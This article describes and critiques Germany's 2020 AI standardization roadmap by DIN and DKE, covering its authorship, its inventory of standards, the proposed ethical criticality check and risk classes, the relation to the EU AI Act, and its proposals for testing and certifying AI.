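# The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence, First Edition (2020)

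## How the roadmap was made and what it found

DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) surveys the technical standards for AI that existed at the time, identifies the ones that German experts thought were missing, and recommends what standards bodies, researchers and governments should do about the gaps. It runs to more than 200 pages and contains over 70 "standardization needs", or gaps that a new or revised standard should fill. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy commissioned it as part of the German government's AI strategy. A second edition followed in December 2022.

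### The standards bodies and the EU AI Act

DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, is a private non-profit association founded in 1917. Since 1975 it has had a contract with the Federal Republic to act as the national standards body. Interested parties define the work programmes of its committees (Sehnert, 2018), and the state does not direct its work. DKE, the German Commission for Electrical, Electronic & Information Technologies, covers electrical engineering and electronics. The engineering association VDE runs it, and it is also a standards committee of DIN.

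DIN represents Germany in CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and in ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. DKE represents it in their electrical counterparts, CENELEC in Europe and IEC worldwide. Almost 90% of DIN and DKE's standards work is European or international, so a gap identified in the roadmap usually leads to a proposal in a committee where Germany is one of many members, and rarely to a purely German standard. The central committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. A DIN committee works out the German position for it.

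DIN and DKE distinguish between standards and specifications. A standard comes from a recognised body and requires the experts to reach consensus on its content. Manufacturers, consumers, universities, authorities and other interested parties can all take part. A specification, such as a DIN SPEC or a technical report, requires neither full consensus nor the involvement of every interested party, so it suits topics that have not yet fully reached the market. Companies can choose whether to use a standard unless a law or a contract refers to it.

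The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk systems. It states those requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards bodies. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

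DIN and DKE published their roadmap almost five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. They knew the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, but not the categories that the law would use. The proposal gave standards bodies a large role, but it also let the Commission issue its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards were missing or insufficient. Filiz Elmas, who coordinated the roadmap at DIN, raised this concern in a talk to computer scientists. Elmas (2021), in *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz*, called this power a back door and objected that the proposal did not say what would justify using it.

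### Who wrote the roadmap

The federal government adopted its AI strategy on 15 November 2018. According to the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the ministries for research, economic affairs and labour had written it together. The strategy had twelve fields of action, and in the tenth, "Set standards", the government promised a roadmap as a joint project with DIN.

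The motive was largely economic. DIN and DKE cite an estimate that standards bring Germany 17 billion euros a year, and they argue that a country whose standards prevail internationally has an advantage because its own rules apply. They also wanted international standards to include European values, in competition with the USA and China.

The German economics ministry (BMWi) and DIN founded a steering group on 1 August 2019, together with figures from industry, politics, research and civil society. DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019) lists 18 members, and the group later grew to 20. Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence chaired it. The public kick-off on 16 October 2019 drew about 300 people. According to BMWi and DIN's joint press release, *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019), the participants split into seven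 workshops, whose topics became those of seven working groups.

The working groups started in January 2020 and finished the manuscript in July. According to Elmas, drafting took seven months and more than 60 meetings. The steering group met six times in 2020 and adopted the final recommendations by consensus in a closed meeting with the heads of the working groups. DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* reports that the roadmap was handed to the government at its Digital Summit on 30 November 2020.

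One working group dealt with basic topics such as terminology, classification and data. Three dealt with questions that cut across industries: ethics and responsible AI; quality, conformity assessment and certification; and IT security. The other three took one field of application each, namely industrial automation, mobility and logistics, and medicine. Out of their work came five main recommendations:

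1. Germany should start a programme to standardise data reference models, so that the AI systems of different companies can exchange data.
2. Standards bodies should create a basic security standard, an umbrella standard for the IT security of all AI systems.
3. Standards should provide a quick initial check of whether a system can cause ethical conflicts at all, so that developers of harmless applications face no extra requirements.
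4. Germany should launch a national programme called "Trusted AI", with the highest priority, to develop test methods on which certification can rest.
5. Standards bodies should work out what is needed from real use cases, and should test and refine draft specifications on them.

The roadmap had 185 authors and 88 other participants, according to its foreword. Corporations supplied 28% of the working group members, research institutes 17%, universities 15%, small and medium-sized companies 14%, associations 12%, and public bodies 8%. Trade unions and employers' liability insurance associations together supplied 5%. Foundations, societies and other non-profits supplied 1%, or about three of the roughly 300 members.

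These figures raise the common worry that companies write the standards for their own products, and the choice of leaders adds to it. People from companies headed four of the seven working groups. Microsoft and IBM jointly led the group on basic topics, which dealt with terminology, and two people from Argo AI, a self-driving technology developer, led the one on mobility. Five of the steering group's 20 members came from companies and five from industry associations, while none came from a trade union or consumer organisation.

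DIN and DKE answer that "it is not the larger party that decides, but the consensus". They offer this as a reason for small companies to take part, since consensus lets them work on an equal footing with international corporations. Consensus does give small firms that take part some protection, because they can hold out against a large one. But it doesn't help groups that are absent, and taking part takes time. The experts were volunteers, and volunteering is easier for someone whose employer sees a commercial interest in the result. DIN adjusted the balance somewhat in 2021, when a coordination group for AI standards took over from the steering group. Elmas lists three of the new group's members under "society and ethics".

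### The inventory of standards

Chapter 6 has four tables that catalogue what existed in 2020. An entry can cover a single document or a whole family of standards.

| What the table lists | Entries |
|---|---|
| Published standards and specifications on AI itself | 12 |
| Published general standards that matter for AI | 38 |
| Standards projects under way | 42 |
| Committees working on AI | 58 |

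As the first row shows, only a dozen published documents dealt explicitly with AI. Half came from two telecommunications bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the European institute ETSI. These cover topics such as service quality in future mobile networks and the detection of emotion in speech. DIN had contributed three, all of them DIN SPECs. Two cover quality and robustness over the life cycle of an AI system, and one covers the development of image recognition systems.

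Only two of the twelve documents were standards by the roadmap's own definition, and both were ITU texts on telecommunications networks. The others were reports, specifications and consortium documents. The single ISO/IEC entry was a technical report that gave an overview of trustworthiness. A company that wanted to show in 2020 that its AI system was safe or fair could cite almost nothing that experts had agreed on by full consensus.

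The second table lists a large body of existing general rules for software, machines and information security, some of which fit AI badly. IEC 61508, the basic standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, advises against using AI for error correction at safety integrity level 2 and above, that is, at every level but the lowest. Partly because of such conflicts, DIN and DKE concluded that a large part of Germany's more than 30,000 standards would need a review for "AI suitability". The government's AI strategy had asked for such a review without defining the term. According to the roadmap, the review would also be difficult in practice because the committees that maintain these standards know their industries in depth but often lack expertise in AI.

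The third table suggests that the shortage of AI standards would be temporary. More than half of the 42 projects were joint work by ISO and IEC on subjects including risk management, data quality, bias and the robustness of neural networks. Many were still proposals or early drafts. The 58 committees outnumbered the published documents on AI by nearly five to one, so duplicated work was as likely a problem as neglected topics.

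The catalogue is limited as evidence because Chapter 6 states that its lists are not complete. In the foreword, however, Wahlster and DIN's chairman Christoph Winterhalter wrote that the roadmap documents all previously published standards and specifications on AI.

Many of the "needs" in the roadmap's list of gaps are not requests for a standard. In the chapter on medicine, one of the 13 needs is for manufacturers to describe their training, validation and test data and explain how they treat outliers, which is a good candidate for standardization. But another is for the legislature to settle who owns health data and how a patient can withdraw data that a system has already learned from, and a third is for a "cultural change" in favour of innovation.

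Some of the most serious gaps are legal. The medicine and mobility groups both found this problem with systems that keep learning after sale. Approval law assumes a product with fixed properties. A medical device is assessed in one technical state, but a system that keeps learning changes after the assessment. The German notified bodies, which assess medical devices before they go on the market, held that such systems could not be certified under the law as it stood. The mobility group also asked for research before any standard. It feared that developers would train systems to pass a known test, and wanted test procedures that change enough to prevent this.

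### Why the roadmap does not define AI

DIN and DKE declined to define artificial intelligence, saying that almost every organisation in the field defines it differently. They wrote that experts disagree on whether the term means a scientific discipline or a property of a system, whether a definition should describe what a system does or how it works inside, and whether it should include words normally used for human intelligence, such as "knowledge".

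Five sample definitions illustrate the difficulty. One, from the OECD, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Another describes AI as a branch of computer science that aims to realise intelligent behaviour on digital computers. Of these two, only the first gives an inspector something to test, because it applies to individual pieces of software rather than to a field of study.

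The roadmap classifies AI rather than defining it. It sorts AI by method (for example machine learning, or reasoning from stored knowledge) and by capability (perception, understanding, action and communication), and includes a matrix of which methods commonly serve which capabilities. A third dimension is criticality, meaning how much harm a system could do in a given use. DIN and DKE suggest that such a scheme could support a labelling requirement for providers to state the methods and capabilities in their products.

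Classifying AI by method avoids a dispute over words, but the classification ages with the technology. The roadmap's table of neural networks lists Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines, both from the 1980s, but not the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The introduction mentions transformers in a passage on machine translation. Lawmakers could not follow the roadmap's example, because a law has to state what it covers. The AI Act's definition is close to the OECD's.

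Another of the five samples came from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI concepts and terminology that SC 42 was then developing under a German editor. The draft dealt with the first disagreement by giving both meanings, a capability of a system and an engineering discipline. It was at the committee draft stage in 2020, and Elmas still listed it at that stage in May 2021. ISO and IEC published the standard in July 2022, about a year and a half after the roadmap, providing the agreed vocabulary that the roadmap had lacked.

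### Whether Germany was first

Wahlster and Winterhalter also claimed in the foreword that Germany was the first country to present a comprehensive analysis of existing and needed AI standards. This is too strong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) submitted a national plan on 9 August 2019, eight days after the German steering group was founded and well over a year before the roadmap appeared. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) responded to a presidential executive order and dealt with the role of federal agencies in AI standards. The accompanying news release, NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development* (2019), describes appendices that list existing IT standards applicable to AI and activities under way, which are also the main contents of chapter 6 of the German roadmap. Standards Australia published its own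 AI standards roadmap in March 2020.

The German roadmap may still be the most detailed of the three documents on gaps, since it covers them by topic and industry. In the American plan, NIST was more doubtful about how much standards could achieve at that point, noting that many decisions remained about whether there was enough scientific and technical basis for standards on some issues. The German roadmap acknowledged the same weakness, citing a considerable need for research on quality metrics and test profiles, but presented it as a reason to start quickly.

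### What happened to the needs

In early 2021, soon after publication, DIN held six workshops to discuss the needs identified in the roadmap and rank them by urgency. About 500 people registered. According to Elmas, DIN then matched the needs with the responsible standards committees and looked at how precisely each need was worded.

The second edition came two years after the first. More than 570 experts worked on it from January 2022, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI*, and Robert Habeck, then economics minister, received it at the Digital Summit on 9 December 2022. The European Commission had by then proposed the AI Act, and the summary flyer, DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence (2nd Edition)*, presents the new edition as support for it.

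DIN's progress report on the first edition, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), covers progress up to 5 February 2024. It counts 83 needs for action, of which only 46 were addressed to standards bodies. Eleven were for legislators and ten for researchers. The remaining 16 were the five main recommendations and various general remarks.

DIN divides the 46 needs for standards into four groups: met, in progress, in preparation, and passed on to the second edition. The shares are 41%, 31%, 26% and 2%, but it is uncertain which share belongs to which group. If they follow the order of the labels in DIN's chart, 41% had moved to the second edition and 2%, or one need, had been met. At most 41%, or 19 of 46, had been met, so most of the standards that the roadmap called for did not yet exist more than three years after its publication. That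 is slow compared with the pace of AI development, but less surprising for international committees that work by consensus.

DIN gives no completion rate for the eleven needs addressed to legislators. It cites talks with politicians at the German and European levels and a position paper on the AI Act that it wrote with DKE. By February 2024, DIN had brought 181 AI experts into standards work, 40 in standards committees and the rest in looser working groups. Corporations appear to have supplied 71 of the 181, a larger share than they had in the groups that wrote the roadmap.

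## The proposed check for ethically critical systems

Recommendation 3 deals with automated decision-making (ADM) systems. An ADM system is software that makes or prepares decisions about people, together with the human process around it. DIN and DKE expected most ethical conflicts to come from ADM systems that learn from data and decide about people, their belongings or their access to scarce resources. They cited research indicating that only a small percentage of the ADM systems in use in Germany could harm individuals or society. Strict rules for all ADM systems would burden many developers whose products pose no such risk.

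DIN and DKE proposed an "initial criticality check", a short test that would work in every industry. It would determine whether a system has to meet transparency and traceability requirements. Only systems subject to these requirements would need a detailed assessment. They hoped that exempting other systems would also counter the accusation that ethics is needless bureaucracy.

According to the ethics chapter, the check "still has to be designed", and the chapter does not list its questions. The roadmap instead offers two schemes for rating criticality, a pyramid and a matrix, each with five grades. Standards bodies could turn either into a quick check by separating the lowest grade from the other four.

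DIN and DKE wanted the check to clarify the matter "quickly and legally", which a standard cannot do alone. Unless a law referred to the standard, a regulator or court could still disagree with the check's result.

### Why the ethics group rated uses

The same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A recommendation system, for example, can pick advertisements or help choose a drug. A certificate for the software alone would not reflect this difference, so the ethics group wanted to rate each system together with its use.

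Many people also share responsibility for what an ADM system does. Programmers write ready-made packages with settings that the buyer may never see. Others collect the data, a data scientist picks one of more than two dozen quality measures, and the organisation that uses the system decides how to act on its output. In one American case, a recruitment system treated distance from the company's headquarters as a sign that an employee would soon leave. The developers removed this criterion because it disadvantaged applicants who could not afford to live nearby.

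The ethics chapter describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can judge the consequences of a technology properly only once it is in wide use, when it is already hard to change. For example, in 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union called for algorithms in every phase of the US penal system because it expected them to make decisions more objective. In 2018, after several studies had found such systems unfair, it argued for a ban on learned systems in the courts.

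This is a problem for any check that developers run before release, because the result depends on a forecast of harm. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, call it a general weakness of criticality ratings. They still consider such ratings necessary but not sufficient, and also want monitoring and fast complaint procedures.

### The five-level pyramid

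The pyramid comes from the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government and published its opinion in October 2019. The commission rates a system by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society. Likelihood depends partly on the system's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects.

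The commission set out duties for each level but gave no examples in its pyramid. DIN and DKE added some, along with a separate set for machine translation.

| Level | Duties the Data Ethics Commission proposed | Examples from DIN and DKE | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures | Purchase recommendations, detection of anomalies in production | Private emails and chats, information from websites |
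| 2 | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, checks after release | Dynamic pricing that is not personalised, automatic claims settlement | Public news portals and social media posts |
| 3 | In addition, approval before use | Automatic lending decisions, fully automated logistics | Technical operating manuals |
| 4 | In addition, stricter transparency and possibly a live interface for the supervisory authority | AI-based medical diagnosis, automated driving | Contracts and medical letters |
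| 5 | Complete or partial ban | Autonomous weapons, systems that override the presumption of innocence | Court testimony |

In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, objected that the commission's scheme ascribed a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine, and warned of overregulation. The objection is overstated, since level 1 covers systems with zero or negligible potential for harm and adds no duties. But someone still has to establish that the drinks machine belongs at level 1, which could be expensive without a simple procedure. Recommendation 3 addresses this concern. Bitkom was also represented on the roadmap's steering group, by Susanne Dehmel.

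### Machine translation as a test case

DIN and DKE used machine translation to show how the pyramid could work with a measured standard of quality. They chose the BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a machine's translation matches translations by human experts. The maximum score is 100. A score of 15 is very bad, and the best systems in 2020 reached just over 45.

The roadmap sets a minimum score of 35 for level 2, 40 for level 3 and 45 for level 4. Level 1 has no minimum, because a bad translation of a private chat does little damage. At level 5, the diagram bans machine translation of court testimony, but the accompanying text rules out only machine translation with "a too high error rate" and requires a sworn human translator instead.

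By these figures, the best systems of 2020 were only just good enough for contracts and medical letters. However, DIN and DKE concede that BLEU cannot judge how serious an error is. It compares sequences of words, so a misplaced "not" lowers the score only slightly even if it reverses the meaning of a sentence. In a medical letter, that error could lead a doctor to believe that an allergic patient has no allergy. The metric is therefore least reliable where the roadmap requires the highest score. The example shows that one technology can belong at all five levels, but the thresholds would not have made a safe standard.

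### Krafft and Zweig's matrix

The ethics chapter relies mainly on a matrix by Tobias Krafft, who headed the roadmap's ethics group, and Katharina Zweig. The matrix's horizontal axis is the potential for harm. This covers the number of people affected, the effect on basic rights, equality and social justice, and the effect on society as a whole, for example when a system selects political news for each reader.

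DIN and DKE warn against calculating this potential by multiplying the damage by its probability. That would equate going out without an umbrella before a storm, which is likely to do a little harm, with a nuclear accident, which is unlikely but catastrophic.

The vertical axis is the restriction of the individual's freedom of action, or how hard it is for someone to escape the harm. It has three main factors:

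- Control is whether a person stands between the system's output and the action. An online shopper decides whether to buy a recommended item, while the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant happens without human approval.
- Selection is whether people can switch to another system or avoid such systems altogether. A monopoly makes this harder.
- Correction is whether people can challenge a decision, and how long that takes.

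A system's position on the two axes puts it in one of five classes. The duties accumulate from class to class:

1. Developers have no transparency duties. If someone suspects harm, a later analysis can move the system to a higher class.
2. A controlling body gets an interface through which it can compare inputs with outputs, and a description of how the system fits into the decision process.
3. The controlling body also gets a complete description of the input data and can verify the stated quality of the system.
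4. The controlling body can trace and verify everything the software does within a reasonable time.
5. Nobody should build the system. Examples are the rating of citizens through constant surveillance, and the identification of terrorists from data so poor that errors are frequent.

DIN and DKE do not apply the matrix to a system step by step. The following example, a tool that ranks job applicants for a large employer, is illustrative and does not come from the roadmap.

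1. *Potential for harm.* The tool could discriminate by sex or origin, which affects a basic right, and it could do so to thousands of applicants a year. It does not threaten lives, and one employer's tool has little effect on society. The potential for harm is medium to high.
2. *Control.* Recruiters read only the top 20 of 500 applications, so in practice the tool rejects the other 480.
3. *Selection.* Applicants can avoid the tool only by not applying. If most employers buy the same product, applying elsewhere does not help either.
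4. *Correction.* Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, and by the time they complain someone else has the job.

These answers suggest class 3. If recruiters read all 500 applications and used the ranking only to decide the reading order, control would improve and class 2 would be defensible. Someone who took a stricter view of discrimination could argue for class 4.

The example is hard to settle because the axes have no units. DIN and DKE did not want rigid boundaries between risk categories, arguing that the treatment of risk depends on social values and that a regulator has to study each case in detail. This is reasonable for the detailed assessment, but a quick check needs at least one firm boundary, between class 1 and class 2, and the roadmap does not define it.

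### Making values measurable

A company must be able to measure a value such as fairness before it can rate the risk to that value. DIN and DKE recommend a model that breaks each value down into criteria, then indicators, and finally observables, which someone can measure or check. For the applicant tool, the value could be fairness, and the criterion could be that equally qualified men and women have the same chance. The indicator could be the difference between their shortlisting rates, and the observables could be the numbers of men and women on the shortlist.

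DIN and DKE wrote that practical use of such models was still in its infancy. VDE SPEC 90012 followed in 2022 and uses this model to describe the trustworthiness of AI systems. Höhndorf (2023) lists it among published national documents in *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene*. The model makes a company's judgements visible, but the company or a regulator still has to decide how large a difference between men and women is acceptable.

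A company rates the risk to each value as low, medium or high. DIN and DKE do not allow it to average these ratings, because they consider a system inadmissible if the risk to even one ethical principle exceeds the limit. Suppose the applicant tool protects personal data very well but discriminates against women. An average would give a medium risk and hide the discrimination, although good data protection does not help the women the tool rejects.

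The rule is less helpful where values conflict. To find out whether the tool discriminates by ethnic origin, the employer needs data on applicants' origin, and collecting it increases the risk to privacy. DIN and DKE acknowledge these conflicts and that the weight of each value depends on the use, but they do not explain what a company should do if reducing one risk pushes another over its limit.

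### Class 4 and neural networks

DIN and DKE concede that, given the state of research in 2020, the traceability required in class 4 excludes many learning methods, such as neural networks. Yet their examples at level 4 of the pyramid are medical diagnosis and automated driving, which both rely heavily on neural networks. The ethics chapter describes the pyramid as a visual form of the matrix. If so, class 4 and level 4 are the same, and the ethics group would have ruled out much of the technology that the medicine and mobility groups wanted to standardise.

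The contradiction is smaller if the two scales are different, as the commission's text suggests. At level 4, the commission wanted strict oversight, possibly including publication of the factors in a calculation and their weights, but it did not demand that an authority be able to trace every decision. Control also improves when a doctor reviews each diagnosis, which could move a diagnostic system down to class 3. This second argument does not apply to a self-driving car, because nobody reviews its decisions before it acts.

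The AI Act avoids this difficulty by allowing neural networks in high-risk systems that meet its requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

### European values in international standards

The roadmap's chapter on basic topics explains why international standards are poorly suited to spreading European values, which DIN and DKE hoped to use them for. ISO, IEC and the ITU must follow World Trade Organization principles, which rule out using an international standard to spread values that lack international recognition.

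World trade rules also limit how Germany can change the finished standard. Höhndorf, who was deputy chair of DIN and DKE's joint AI committee, notes that regional and national bodies should adopt international standards unchanged. German experts therefore cannot easily write European values into an ISO standard, or add them when Germany adopts it.

DIN and DKE offer a partial solution in the ethics chapter, where they suggest that measurable values are easier to justify internationally, even when countries hold different values. ISO could, for instance, standardise a way to measure discrimination in recruitment while each country set its own limit. This would spread only a method of measurement, much less than DIN and DKE had hoped for. The other option is a purely European standard, which, according to Höhndorf, the European bodies write where no international standard exists or where particular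 concerns justify it.

### Why the chapter leaves out generative AI

The ethics chapter concentrates on "decision-making AI", which reduces input data to a decision or assessment. It sets aside "generating AI", which produces new data, such as photorealistic faces. DIN and DKE reason that the ethical problems of a decision-making system already arise during its design, so a standard for the development process can reduce them. They argue that the problems of a generating system, such as deepfakes, appear only when it is used, and its countless possible uses are difficult to foresee.

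This reasoning does not fit the rest of the chapter well. The pyramid and the matrix both rate a system in the context of its use, which works for generated text and images too. DIN and DKE also admit that the boundary is unclear. Police could base decisions on computer-generated images of suspects. Machine translation belongs to neither category, although it is the roadmap's most detailed example of the pyramid.

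The omission became more serious once chatbots were in general use, because the same language model can both write a letter and rank job applicants. By April 2024, DIN had a user group on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to its *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024).

### The AI Act's risk categories

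The European Commission's White Paper had proposed separating high-risk AI from all other AI. The ethics group objected that this "does not do justice to this complex problem" and predicted that a more differentiated approach would prevail. DIN and DKE were inconsistent on this point. In the chapter on basic topics, they wrote that a split into low and high risk "can be sufficient" for a first classification during development, though they preferred a finer split.

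The prediction was partly right. Heesen and colleagues describe four categories in the Commission's 2021 proposal: a ban for unacceptable risk, requirements before sale for high risk, transparency duties for low risk, and no requirements for minimal risk. The adopted Act kept this basic structure, but most of its detailed requirements apply only to the high-risk category, which is not graded further. Software that assesses creditworthiness is generally high-risk under the Act, and so is most AI-based medical diagnosis, while the roadmap puts the first at level 3 and the second at level 4. In practice, many companies still mainly need to know whether their system is high-risk.

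The Act also relies more on lists than on ratings. An AI system is high-risk if EU product law requires an independent body to assess it or the product whose safety depends on it. It is also generally high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and law enforcement. Considerations like Krafft and Zweig's matter earlier, in judging whether further systems are as risky as those already listed. The 2021 proposal's criteria for this included the number of users and people's dependence on the result.

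Article 6(3) of the Act comes closest to recommendation 3. It exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. A tool that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics would remain high-risk even if recruiters read every application, whereas in the matrix this human review could lower the tool's class.

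In a guide for companies, Bitkom (2024) turned these rules into a sequence of questions, including whether the exemption applies and whether the system poses a low risk. Companies therefore have something like the check that DIN and DKE proposed, but it comes from the law and an industry association's guide rather than a standard.

### What became of the check

DIN and DKE followed up the idea. Höhndorf reports that by May 2023 their joint AI committee had an ad hoc group on a criticality matrix and taxonomy. In its progress report of February 2024, DIN assigned recommendation 3 to ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessment that was then a draft and that ISO and IEC published in 2025. An impact assessment examines how a system could affect people and society, so it resembles the detailed study that the quick check was supposed to spare most developers. DIN's list of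 the second edition's six main recommendations does not include the check.

DIN also developed a specification on AI risks, DIN/TS 92004, which it began in May 2022 and published in July 2024. The project description, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists three objectives: reliability, the avoidance of unwanted bias, and autonomy and control. The specification helps developers, providers and operators identify and analyse risks to each objective but does not cover how to reduce them.

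The part on autonomy and control overlaps with Krafft and Zweig's vertical axis because it covers both the division of tasks between people and AI and information for those affected. The table of contents in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) lists a table of risk categories for each objective but no clause for a quick first check. Neither of DIN's 2024 progress reports links the specification to recommendation 3.

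For high-risk systems, the main work has moved to the European standards bodies. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard for the AI Act published in May 2026, requires a provider to set criteria for the risks it will accept, test the system and control the risks that remain. A non-binding annex covers how to assess how far a system interferes with fundamental rights. This brings the ethics group's concerns into a European standard, but the standard is late. In its committee report for 2025, DIN wrote that the experts working on standards for the AI Act were having great difficulty reaching consensus and would miss the Commission's deadline.

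## The proposed programme for testing and certifying AI

DIN and DKE gave "the highest priority" only to Recommendation 4. They argued that AI lacked reliable test procedures, so nobody could support a claim that a system was trustworthy, which would make buyers hesitate and slow the industry's growth. They wanted the national "Trusted AI" programme to try new test methods on real applications and turn the results into standards for certification.

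The programme would start by extending existing IT security tests to AI. Companies would then try the new tests in pilot projects, on AI already mature enough for industrial use. DIN and DKE expected the pilots to produce test profiles for common uses, which would make each later test cheaper. They also wanted a federal network of test facilities and, eventually, a European standard. An early model was a federally funded project whose partners were trying to build a complete argument for why pedestrian detection in self-driving cars is safe.

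DIN and DKE hoped that Germany could lay the foundation for the world's first AI certification programme, although Malta had announced a national one in 2019. They set no budget or deadline for the proposed programme, Trusted AI, and did not say which ministry should run it.

The roadmap recommended that the programme, its top priority, build on "Certified AI", a joint programme of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The two heads of the working group on quality and certification, Maximilian Poretschkin and Daniel Loevenich, came from these two organisations. They were obvious experts to ask, but the recommendation was also a request to expand their employers' work.

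### The five phases of conformity assessment

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. It can cover a product, a process, a person or the way an organisation is run. A product's manufacturer or buyer can assess it, but only confirmation by an independent third party counts as certification.

DIN and DKE divide the process into five phases. The camera in this example, which reads speed limit signs, is illustrative.

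1. *Selection.* The assessor chooses the requirements, the methods and the sample. The camera might have to read 95% of 500 signs in mixed weather.
2. *Determination.* The assessor collects evidence by driving past the signs and inspecting the development records.
3. *Review.* The assessor asks whether the evidence is suitable and sufficient. If it never rained during the test drives, it is not.
4. *Decision.* The assessor decides whether the camera has met the requirements.
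5. *Attestation.* The assessor issues a formal statement, such as a test report or a certificate.

With AI, most of the difficulty comes in the first three phases. In 2020 there was little agreement on what to require of a learning system, how to measure it or how much evidence was enough.

### Measuring a property and judging the result

DIN and DKE separate two levels of testing. A technical test confirms a property of the system, such as its precision and recall. For the camera, precision is the share of reported signs that were really there, and recall is the share of real signs that it reported. The second level, evaluation, then determines whether these values are good enough for a particular use, and whether the system meets legal, ethical and social requirements.

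The Roadmap expected standards mainly for the technical level, because questions at the evaluation level are often a matter for regulation or public debate. This division is useful in practice because laboratories in Germany and Korea can agree on how to measure recall even if their governments accept different road safety risks.

The levels are harder to separate than this suggests, because someone has to choose what to measure. A camera set to report a road sign only at very high confidence will have high precision and low recall, and whether precision or recall matters more depends on what the car does with the result. DIN and DKE concede that the right metric can depend heavily on the use. Buyers may also misread a technical certificate as evidence that the product suits their purpose.

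### The traffic sign example

Camera-based sign recognition was already common in cars in 2020. The software compares the camera image with other information, such as the navigation map, the rain sensor and the time, because some limits apply only in certain conditions. DIN and DKE cite a test in which 12 cars drove a course with 40 speed limit signs. The worst system recognised 13 signs (32.5%) and the best recognised 38 (95%). The systems had particular trouble with signs covered with tape, displays in tunnels and on gantries, and limits that applied only to a turning lane.

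DIN and DKE wrote that autonomous driving would need a rate of 99.9%. They saw considerable liability risks below 80% even for a system that only assists the driver. They did not explain how they arrived at either figure. For certification, they wanted a standard set of training data for traffic signs, together with benchmark tests.

A course of 40 signs is far too short to support a claim of 99.9%. The following calculation does not come from the roadmap. If a camera reads each sign correctly with probability *p*, the chance that it reads *n* signs in a row without an error is *p* to the power of *n*. A camera with a true rate of only 95% would still get all 40 signs right about 13% of the time. Suppose a tester wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a camera whose true rate is 99.9% or lower. Then:

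0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The tester needs about 3,000 trials without error. If the camera makes one error, the number rises to about 4,700. By the same method, a perfect run on the 40-sign course would support a rate of only about 93%.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of real driving. Driving the same course 75 times would give 3,000 readings of only 40 signs. Supporting the 99.9% claim separately for rain, darkness and tunnels would take about 3,000 trials for each condition. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever an update changes the model.

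A camera that reads 99.9% of signs correctly would still misread one every ten days, on average, in a car that passes 100 signs a day. The map might catch some of these errors, so the camera's accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether the car is safe. DIN and DKE make a similar point with a conventional garbage truck, whose potential for harm they rate as minimal even though it uses the same recognition technology as a self-driving car.

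### Why learning systems are hard to certify

Inspectors can read the code of a conventional program and sometimes prove that it does what its specification requires. A learning system gets much of its behaviour from data, and nobody can fully specify, for example, what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Such a system is also rarely right every time. DIN and DKE propose that a test define a sufficient level of accuracy and require an argument that the system reaches it. Other safeguards would have to cover the cases the system gets wrong, and risk management for the particular use would determine which residual risks are tolerable.

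Researchers can prove properties of some neural networks mathematically by translating the network into logical formulas or linear constraints and checking these with software. However, the computing effort grows very quickly with the number of parameters, and DIN and DKE listed the verification of neural networks as a subject for more research.

A test result can also go out of date. In concept drift, the system's surroundings change, for instance when a country redesigns its road signs. In model drift, the system itself changes because it keeps learning from its users. DIN and DKE suggest avoiding model drift by changing the model only through structured updates that preserve the tested properties. For concept drift, they suggest continuous monitoring of performance indicators, safeguards that keep the system out of critical states, and a human supervisor. They admit that the choice of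 indicators was still a research question. Elsewhere in the chapter, they warn that organisations may come to trust automated decisions blindly, which would make the human supervisor a weaker safeguard.

A learned model often gives no reliable measure of its own uncertainty. The uncertainty may come from poor data, a model too simple for the task, or an unpredictable process, such as the weather several weeks ahead. A reliable measure would allow a layered design in which the driver takes over from the AI when uncertainty is too high. Researchers had methods for this in 2020, including calibrating the finished model and using redundant models, but DIN and DKE still considered efficient and generally applicable methods "urgently required". The layered design fails if the measured uncertainty is low when the model is wrong, or if it rises too late for the driver to react.

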